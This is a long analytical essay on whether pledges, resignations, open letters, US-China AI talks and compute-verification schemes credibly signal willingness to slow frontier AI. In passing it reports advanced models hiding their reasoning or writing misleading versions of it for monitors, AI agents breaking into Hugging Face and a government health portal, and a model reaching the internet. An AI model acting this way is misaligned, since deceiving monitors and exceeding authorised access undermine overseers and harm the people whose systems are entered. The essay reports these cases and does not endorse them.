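| Resigning | Salary and influence inside the company | The departure, but often not the reason |
| Giving up equity | Possibly most of their wealth | The terms, if someone publishes them |
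| Refusing to work | Pay, perhaps the job and a visa | Whether people are absent, but hardly what it costs the company |

### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a six-month pause did not bind its signatories. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI executives Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible. The three executives went on building more powerful models after signing, which did not conflict with the statement because it asked for no particular action.

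Governments responded more than the companies did. The White House obtained its first voluntary commitments from AI companies in July, President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November. ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue, so it is hard to say how much of this the letters caused. They probably made it easier for officials to discuss the risk of extinction without sounding eccentric.

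### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that AI capabilities could then outrun people's ability to control them. It adds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter asks only that the US government back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, and does not call for anyone to slow down now.

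The number of signatures grew quickly. The letter had 1,134 at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter's website showed 1,171 names the next day, and The Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* soon reported 1,293.

Many of the signatories were senior. They included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. He also reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the names with staff numbers on LinkedIn:

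| Employer | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff may have been more worried than the others, but they also had the least to fear from signing because their chief executive had signed. The percentages are consistent with either explanation.

OpenAI employees also risked little by signing, because they were agreeing with management. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the letter's language, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed the letter. In its endorsement, OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", if progress became fast enough.

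People with very different views signed the same text, so readers cannot infer a signatory's position from the signature alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

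Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, criticised this vagueness. He thought a phrase like "emerging risks" let the public imagine manageable security problems while some signatories had the end of humanity in mind. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but defends it, because many of the most important signatories would not have signed a blunter letter. Both are probably right. The organisers attracted a wide range of signatories by asking for very little, so a lawmaker who reads the letter can tell that many people are concerned, but not how concerned they are.

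### What a cheap signature can still do

The letter could still create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the others know. Suppose 1,000 researchers privately want their companies to prepare for a slowdown, but each will say so at work only if they expect at least 500 others to do the same. If each guesses that only 100 would, they all keep quiet, and their silence seems to confirm the guess.

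Sending employees and researchers the results of a confidential survey could correct their beliefs about one another's views. They might still keep quiet, because none of them could be sure that the others had read the results. A public list of 1,000 names removes that doubt, because everyone on it can see it and knows that the others can too.

A signature can be informative without being costly because the researchers mostly want to learn what the others think and have little reason to mislead one another. Cheap talk works under these conditions, which don't hold between rival companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help create common knowledge. He also wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

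Everyone at OpenAI now knows that senior people at Anthropic want pacing tools to exist, but not whether they would accept a smaller bonus, a lost lead or a lower share price to use them. To find that out, the organisers would have had to ask for something that some signatories would refuse.

The day after the launch, Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. OpenAI stopped some training in August, but after the Hugging Face attack it had strong reasons of its own to do so.

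### Criticising an employer while still working there

When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that concern tends to increase with seniority inside AI companies, as International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports.

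Sceptics often dismiss talk of extinction as a way of making a product sound powerful. That explains Hubinger's 10 percent estimate better than it explains his admission that the company had no plan, which was awkward for a head of alignment science to publish weeks before a stock market prospectus. But he probably risked less than he would have at most companies, because Anthropic has always presented itself as worried about AI and its chief executive was about to call for a slowdown. The same words would have been a stronger signal from an employee of a company that denied the danger.

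Other employees have spoken only anonymously. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers had also seen advanced models hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

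Anonymity makes it safer for employees to talk, but it hides what they are risking. Readers cannot tell how many of the sources worked at either company or how senior they were, and have to trust the journalist on both. The number of sources helps, since a personal grievance is less likely to explain the accounts of two dozen people than the account of one.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to the delay in pretraining. The first point is a good answer to people who want the companies to reserve their best models for internal use, since a company that did so could keep racing and outsiders would find it harder to see. Six days later Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, and nobody outside the company can tell whether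 staff pressure contributed.

### Kokotajlo's equity in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

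Refusing to sign the agreement was an unusually good signal. A departing employee who had nothing critical to say could sign and keep the shares without losing anything of value, so only someone who wanted to remain free to speak had a reason to refuse and give up the shares.

After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the threat to cancel shares, so Kokotajlo kept his. His decision is just as informative, because he made it when he expected to lose them. In June he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to let staff warn the public about risks without retaliation. In September 2025, California gave employees of frontier developers some legal protection for such warnings. The campaign changed OpenAI's exit terms but did not visibly slow its research.

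### Coxon's resignation in 2026

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then, from May 2026, at Anthropic. He told his managers about his concerns and considered moving to safety work, but decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* He also met Kokotajlo, who told him leaving was the right decision.

He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees there own their shares only after six. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he therefore left with none. He would have reached six months in November, the month Anthropic went public. Nobody has published how many shares he gave up.

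The timing of the resignation is better evidence of Coxon's beliefs than the resignation itself. Someone who was tired of the job, or who wanted a new career as a commentator, could have waited two months and left with the shares. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027, and a two-month delay would matter to someone who believes that. Giving up the shares helped attract attention, which brought him some benefit, but he could hardly have known beforehand that more than 100 million people would see his posts.

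He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might gain if Anthropic suffered, but this is a weak reason to doubt him because he accused both companies. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but worried about what the pressure to race would do later. This makes him more believable, but it also means his resignation is evidence of what he feared, not of any particular misconduct.

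Giving up a fortune can prove that a person is sincere, but a sincere person can still be mistaken about AI. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of the man who gave up his shares, "I think he's wrong." Hubinger and Marks had access to similar evidence and broadly agreed with him, which did more to answer that objection than his loss of the shares did.

Resigning also has a drawback for the cause, because a company that loses its most worried employees has fewer people left to argue for caution, and its remaining staff may be more willing to race. Coxon tried to limit this in his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* ("Blood-curdling AI confession") published in Turkish, by urging researchers still at the labs to use the moment to demand different conditions. He was optimistic about coordination and thought warnings like the Hugging Face attack had made a pacing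 agreement between American labs more feasible.

### What lawmakers and companies did next

Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. House Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. On 16 September a bipartisan group sent those leaders a letter urging them to respond to recent "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (FedScoop, 2026, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). The summer's break-ins by AI agents may have prompted that letter as much as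 Coxon did.

New York City's council moved faster, hearing testimony on 5 October from Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. One of the bills under discussion would give whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from their reports.

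That bill would make speaking out less of a sacrifice, and a whistleblower who expected a reward could no longer claim to have nothing to gain. But the reward depends on a violation that investigators can confirm, so the evidence would matter more than the whistleblower's motives. Such rewards suit reports of broken rules much better than warnings like Coxon's, which concern things that have not happened yet.

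Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after Coxon resigned, and the resignation may have hastened it. But Anthropic was already moving toward pacing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

### A pledge to stop work together

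One researcher leaving hardly slows a company with thousands of employees, but several hundred leaving at once might. Under the LessWrong proposal, researchers would pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for at least $K$ months if at least $N$ employees at each frontier lab signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The seven suggested labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

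The organisers would first survey lab employees on what version they might accept. They would then build a secure website where researchers signed with their real names and proved where they worked. The site would publish a running count for each lab without naming the lab, and would reveal the signatories only if every lab reached the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 100 people per lab and the stoppage lasts three months. These two invented sets of pledges differ at only one lab:

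| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold met | 310 | 240 | 190 | 130 | 115 | 104 | 101 | 1,190 | All 1,190 stop work |
| Threshold not met | 310 | 240 | 190 | 130 | 115 | 104 | 60 | 1,149 | Nobody has to stop |

In the second case, lab G is 40 pledges short, which releases the 1,089 people who signed at the other six labs. The rule protects signatories from handing an advantage to a lab whose staff keep working, but it also lets the least willing lab block the stoppage. *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that the threshold would be hard to reach. xAI was missing from that letter even though signing it carried almost no risk, and xAI's employees would presumably be even less willing to risk their jobs.

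A pledge is also weaker evidence of a signatory's commitment while the trigger is unlikely. If three months away from work would be a loss of 30 units to a researcher, the expected loss from pledging is 0.6 units when the trigger has a 2 percent chance of being met and 15 when it has an even chance. Pledges made when the count is near the threshold therefore reveal much more than early ones, which reveal little.

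The public count could undo this, because half-hearted signatories could also use it to tell when to withdraw. The author wants people to be able to revoke a pledge if their circumstances change, particularly if they leave their lab. Organisers might have to block withdrawals for other reasons once the count neared the threshold, or the last few pledges could set off a rush to withdraw.

Retaliation is the most obvious obstacle. Employers could dismiss people who walked out. The author also doubts that any way of verifying a work email address is risk-free, so a company might identify signatories before the pledge is triggered. Immigrants would risk more than their jobs, since someone on an H-1B visa, a common American work permit for skilled staff, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Researchers in China could also face government scrutiny.

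These risks would make a pledge a stronger signal, but they also make a low number of signatures hard to interpret. The author suggests that a low number would show that researchers are reluctant to act and would strengthen the case for regulation. It might equally show that many researchers are worried but need their jobs to keep a visa or pay a mortgage.

The stoppage might also achieve less than its organisers hoped. A commenter on the proposal argued that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author thought the labs still needed their staff but conceded that the window for a walkout to have a major effect might be closing. In November, METR found that AI itself was probably responsible for much of Anthropic's acceleration. If models can do more of the missing researchers' work, a walkout would disrupt the company less, even though the researchers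 would give up just as much to take part.

### Scientists outside the companies

Academic scientists have sometimes halted dangerous research by agreeing not to do it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes such agreements among the ways to slow AI. A LessWrong author took inspiration from biologists who gave up work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Those biologists had pioneered the field, so their withdrawal removed some of the people best able to continue it. Computer science professors who renounce frontier AI remove almost none of the people building it, because companies train the largest models.

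Scientists can tell governments that experts on both sides of a rivalry see the same danger. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western researchers since 2023, including Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called for states to fund independent research on verification.

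Most of these scientists do not depend on an AI company's share price, which removes one reason to doubt them. But many would benefit from more funding for safety research, and they would give up little if governments adopted their red lines. Their agreement is most useful on technical questions, where a government may suspect its rival's officials of inventing a danger to slow its progress. A Chinese scientist's signature may also indicate something about the Chinese government's views, because academics in China have limited freedom to back international positions that officials oppose. Western governments can only guess whether those officials approve of the position or just tolerate it.

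In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper on the risk of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. According to Exame, they found that some tentative extrapolations pointed to the automation of months-long research projects by mid-2028. Other experts can check such a forecast without knowing what the researchers would sacrifice for it. But a company that accepted every number in the paper would still not know whether its rivals would slow down, and the researchers could not promise that for them.

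The seismologists who worked on the nuclear test ban could not stop a test, but they were useful to negotiators because they could design the instruments that would detect one. AI researchers could do similar work on verification without waiting for a company to slow down.

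## The United States and China: statements, talks and restraint

Most of the companies at or near the frontier of AI are American or Chinese. Either government could order all its own developers to stop if it had the legal powers, which no chief executive or researcher can do, but neither has offered to. The two governments have issued statements about human control, agreed to talk and fought over chips. Each has to judge from these actions how the other would respond if it slowed its own developers down.

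### The nuclear statement of November 2024

President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping, China's leader, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported afterwards that the two men had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and had agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

Neither leader gave up much by making the statement, which was not a treaty and carried no penalties. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a person involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine.

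Compliance with the statement was also almost impossible to check. Countries closely guard how they pass launch orders, and a foreign observer cannot tell what software runs in a command centre. The wording covered only the launch decision, so either side could still use AI in the early-warning systems that inform it. A president with only ten minutes to respond to a false alarm from such a system would still formally be in control of the decision.

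Cheap talk can still be informative when neither side gains by lying, which was roughly the situation in Lima. Both countries are safer if neither automates a nuclear launch, and a military planner who believes the other side will not automate has less reason to do so first. But a government intent on winning the AI race could have agreed just as readily, so the statement was almost no evidence of whether either country would slow its AI development.

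### One agreement with two names

Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
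| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

President Trump prefers to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. Mint reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The Chinese text kept the usual term.

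The name matters little, but within a day the two governments were giving different accounts of what they had agreed. They could also differ over the meaning of "incident", with worse results. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American text does not define the word.

### What the November meeting produced

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

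Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

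Bessent described a more specific agreement on military AI, but he gave two versions of it. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A missile-defence battery that fired by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. Either version goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, the Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

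The leaders exchanged views on AI in November, which may be all that the September texts required. Public accounts of that week do not mention a separate session where specialists compared testing methods, or a start date for the channel.

### What a working incident channel would need

A channel would be most useful if AI agents from one country got into computers in the other by accident. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche observes in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking if something similar happened between the United States and China.

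Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise Washington might learn from Beijing that an American AI agent was inside a Chinese power grid.

The governments would then need to agree on when to notify each other. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's threshold, a government would send a warning once the agent got in, while under Chan's it might wait until the damage was clear. Earlier warnings are more useful, but a lower threshold would produce more of them, and each could expose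 a company's weaknesses to a foreign government.

Triolo also expects the channel to need technical staff. They would have to work quickly. When one of OpenAI's models reached the internet in September, someone at the company was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes, but a warning to Beijing that had to pass through company lawyers, a regulator and diplomats could take days. In mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

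The receiver also has to believe the alert. A government attacking on purpose might call the intrusion an accident to gain time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing thinks an intrusion is 70 percent likely to be accidental. It expects Washington to send an alert after 90 percent of accidents and, as a ruse, after 60 percent of deliberate attacks. An alert then raises Beijing's estimate only to 78 percent.

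If the alert had to include the technical details needed to shut the agents out, an attacker would rarely send it, because doing so would ruin the attack. If Beijing expected such an alert after only 5 percent of deliberate attacks, receiving one would raise its estimate that the attack was not deliberate to 98 percent. Sharing those details would also be a risk for an honest government, since they might reveal how an American company's agents work or which software flaws they use. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

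### Washington's mixed signals

The day after the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later, he announced the joint guardrails.

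These statements are compatible if Washington wants to avoid accidents and misunderstandings without slowing down, which is probably the best reading of them. American interest in talks is therefore very weak evidence of interest in a joint slowdown.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence is the H200, a second-tier model, and Bessent says they have ordered few. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told Fox News that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

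Export controls cost American chip makers sales, but that does not make them a signal of caution. A cautious American government might want the controls because a longer lead would make it safer to slow down, while a government set on racing would want them because they help it win. If both types would impose them equally often, the controls should not change Beijing's estimate of which type it faces.

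US export controls on chips can still change what Beijing does. A country that expects to lose access to the best foreign chips has more reason to build its own quickly and less reason to expect anything in return for restraint. Washington could make the controls more informative by saying which ones it would relax and what China would first have to let inspectors verify.

Chinese officials also have to guess whose views a US policy reflects. Bessent is more hawkish on China than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has favoured selling it American chips. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says officials in Beijing think divisions within the administration are driving the latest curbs. If they are right, a new restriction may show which officials won the latest internal argument rather than what the president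 would do in a joint slowdown.

### Beijing's mixed signals

Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)). China has also campaigned for international rules, and in July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. A month later the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through most of the Chinese economy by 2030.

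A government can consistently want both rules and a strong industry. But the country in second place can gain from international rules, because they might restrain the leader or give other countries a say in what the leader does. China would therefore have reason to call for such rules whether or not it was willing to slow down. Adopting a safety rule that put Chinese developers at a disadvantage against American ones would be better evidence that it was willing.

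Chinese commentators tend to judge Washington by its chip policy. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization says the United States must take concrete steps to remove the friction it has introduced. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University says working teams should now carry out what the presidents have agreed. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage.

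Global Times is a state-run newspaper and is unlikely to print criticism of Beijing's own policy. But on this point, Cui's description is close to what American officials say. Bessent argues that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Trump said after the meeting that "whoever wins SI wins".

### Why the same proposal can look unfair to both sides

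Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and both countries consider halting large training runs for a year. Chinese officials might object that the halt would keep them in second place. American officials might object that China would spend the year building chip factories and studying published research, and would restart closer behind. Both objections could be right, because a halt could preserve the American lead in current models while China gained ground in the chips and knowledge needed to build the next ones.

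Sharing test methods raises similar suspicions. A good test for dangerous hacking ability shows how to draw that ability out of a model, so the side with the better tests may fear giving that knowledge away. The other side may fear that those tests will become a standard designed around its rival's products.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the two countries might not be able to achieve much more than September's limited results. Chan argues that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to allow talks. If so, the United States may become less willing to talk as its lead shrinks, even though China could then offer more.

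An arms control treaty proves a government's goodwill only if its terms favour the other side, as Yoder argued. Neither the United States nor China has proposed such terms. China has not offered to slow its chip programme, and the United States has not offered chips in exchange for inspections.

### Reassuring a rival that fears American dominance

Patell and Guest study the danger if the United States pulled far ahead in AI. Rival governments might fear that AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. If they thought it would use this advantage to end their existence as states, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", they might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

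Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, and note that experts disagree widely about the chance of a preventive war. But a rival might act on the fear of one alone. It might not be reassured that American companies are independent of the government either, since Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

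In the paper, "restraint" means a promise not to use overwhelming power against other states. A country could keep that promise while developing AI at full speed. The promise addresses the fear of what the winner of a race would do, but not the danger that an AI system escapes its developer's control.

Uncertainty makes this kind of reassurance easier. Let $a$ be the probability a rival assigns to a decisive advantage being possible, $b$ the probability that the United States would be the one to get it, and $r$ the probability that it would then trample the rival. If being trampled would cost the rival $L$ and a preventive war would cost it $W$, the rival is tempted to attack when

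$$a\,b\,r\,L > W.$$

In an example with invented values, $L$ is 100, $W$ is 20, and an attack would certainly prevent the American advantage. If the rival is sure that the United States will gain the advantage, $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and the rival is tempted to attack unless $r$ is 0.2 or lower. To lower $r$ from 0.6 to 0.2, the rival would need to see a signal that a restrained United States is at least six times as likely to send as an aggressive one.

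Suppose that $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.6. The limit on $r$ rises to 0.67, and the same rival has no reason to attack even without a new signal. But the margin is small. If $a$ rose to 0.8, the limit would fall to 0.42 and the rival would again be tempted to attack. A president who says publicly that whoever wins AI wins may raise $a$ in Beijing while his diplomats try to lower $r$.

The United States would therefore find it easier to offer reassurance while the outcome of the race is still in doubt.

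### The main options and two tests

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that the United States could begin soon:

- Diplomacy, mainly to keep contacts open and find out whether rivals believe American assurances.
- Respect for other countries' sovereignty as a principle in model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave.
- Senior officials with a record of supporting the limited use of force.
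- More oversight of secret programmes that develop weapons with AI.
- A stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force.

They think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. Some could also backfire. For example, if the Pentagon wrote special rules for AI-derived weapons, rivals might conclude that such weapons were close.

Besides holding assets in escrow, the more speculative options include "active shields" (weapons that could fire only in response to aggression) and automatic systems that would destroy or lock American assets if the United States struck first. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such measures today.

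The five questions give different results for a law on Congress's role and for the escrow of AI chips abroad. The equivalent of a racing type here is an American government that would use a decisive advantage aggressively.

| Question | Congress must approve a first strike | AI chips held in escrow abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the receiver? | Governments that fear an American attack | The same governments |
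| What does it cost? | Some presidential freedom and speed | Less secure computing, and the chips themselves if the promise fails |
| Would an aggressive government pay? | Probably, if it expected a compliant Congress or could act covertly | Less likely, if the chips remained valuable and hard to recapture |
| Could outsiders observe it? | They could read the law but not secret briefings | They could count the chips, if the host let them in, but not those hidden elsewhere |
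| What have receivers done? | Nothing, because no such law exists | Nothing, because nobody has tried it |

The law's value would depend on its details. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week, so a quick strike by autonomous systems might have fallen outside it. Presidents can also limit notice of covert action to eight congressional leaders, and sometimes delay it. A law that kept those exceptions would reassure few rivals.

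Escrow is the better signal because a breach would lead to a material loss, but it conflicts with current US policy. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. That stance would make a reversal more informative, though China would still need to trust the host country to seize or disable the chips after a breach.

### What governments can do that companies cannot

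A government can pass a law that binds every developer in the country. A cautious company would then not have to stop while its domestic competitors carried on, and it would need no antitrust exemption to obey the law. The White House Accord, by contrast, relies on its six signatories to keep their promises. A government can also compel companies to hand over records and let foreign inspectors into data centres, much as Moscow admitted American seismologists near its test site.

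But governments change. Biden made the 2024 statement two months before he left office, and it could not bind his successor. In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, but Trump has only two years left in office. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that this had made it harder for Trump to deliver on his promises.

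A statute would outlast a president unless Congress repealed it. Ratifying a treaty on AI would take two-thirds of the Senate, and a later president might still withdraw. Xi faces no term limit, so his promises may last longer, but China has no opposition party or independent court to expose or punish a breach.

Governments can also hide more than companies. Officials may limit details of the most secret American military programmes to a handful of people in Congress, and China publishes very little about its own. Either country could halt civilian AI training while a military laboratory continued, and would find it hard to prove that it had no such laboratory.

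Finally, governments may not know what their companies are doing. A president cannot credibly promise Beijing that no American developer is training a dangerous model if he depends on developers to tell him. The reporting laws needed for an incident channel would also help here. They would be a weak signal of caution, because a government that wanted to race would also want to know what its companies had built. But the other side could read the laws, and neither government could keep a more ambitious promise without them.

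## Building the means to verify limits on AI

Under reporting laws, a government would learn what its own companies claim to be doing. A rival government would want evidence that didn't rely on the word of the companies or their government, and nobody can yet supply such evidence for most limits on AI.

### What inspectors would have to check

If the United States and China agreed to cap the amount of computation used to train any AI model, inspectors would need to know where the AI chips were, what work they were doing (including any large training runs), and what the finished models could do.

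Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to track. Anyone can copy code and data, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into declared and undeclared computing. For declared work, inspectors confirm that the host did what it reported and that the resulting models have the required properties. For undeclared work, they have to show that known data centres did nothing else and that nobody has a hidden one. This is usually harder because it requires proving that something did not happen.

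### One data centre, from the first count to the last check

In this example, the host of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips has promised that for 30 days it will use them only for inference (running existing models for customers) and not for training. The procedure below simplifies the one in Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, and adds a check on power use.

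It relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

| Step | What the host reveals | What the inspector learns | How the host might still cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | The inside of the building | How many chips there are and how the cables run | Keep other chips elsewhere |
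| Record the traffic | Hashes of everything entering or leaving; the host keeps the data | Almost nothing yet, but the host can no longer alter its records unnoticed | Hide messages in ordinary traffic, or keep the results inside |
| Check a random sample | The chosen records, inside a sealed computing room | Whether rerunning the work gives the recorded answers | Misreport so little that the sample misses it |
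| Account for chip time | Power readings and the total declared work | How much computing remains unexplained | Do the declared work more cheaply than claimed and use the spare capacity |

The sealed room has no connection to the outside. It releases only a result in a form both sides agreed on in advance, such as "match" or "mismatch", so the inspector never sees customers' questions or the model itself.

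If the host misreports a fraction $f$ of its records and the inspector checks $k$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching a host that misreported 0.1 percent of its records. The number of checks needed does not grow with total traffic, so sampling remains practical even at a very large site. If the host falsified only 0.01 percent of its records, the same number of checks would have a 27 percent chance of catching it.

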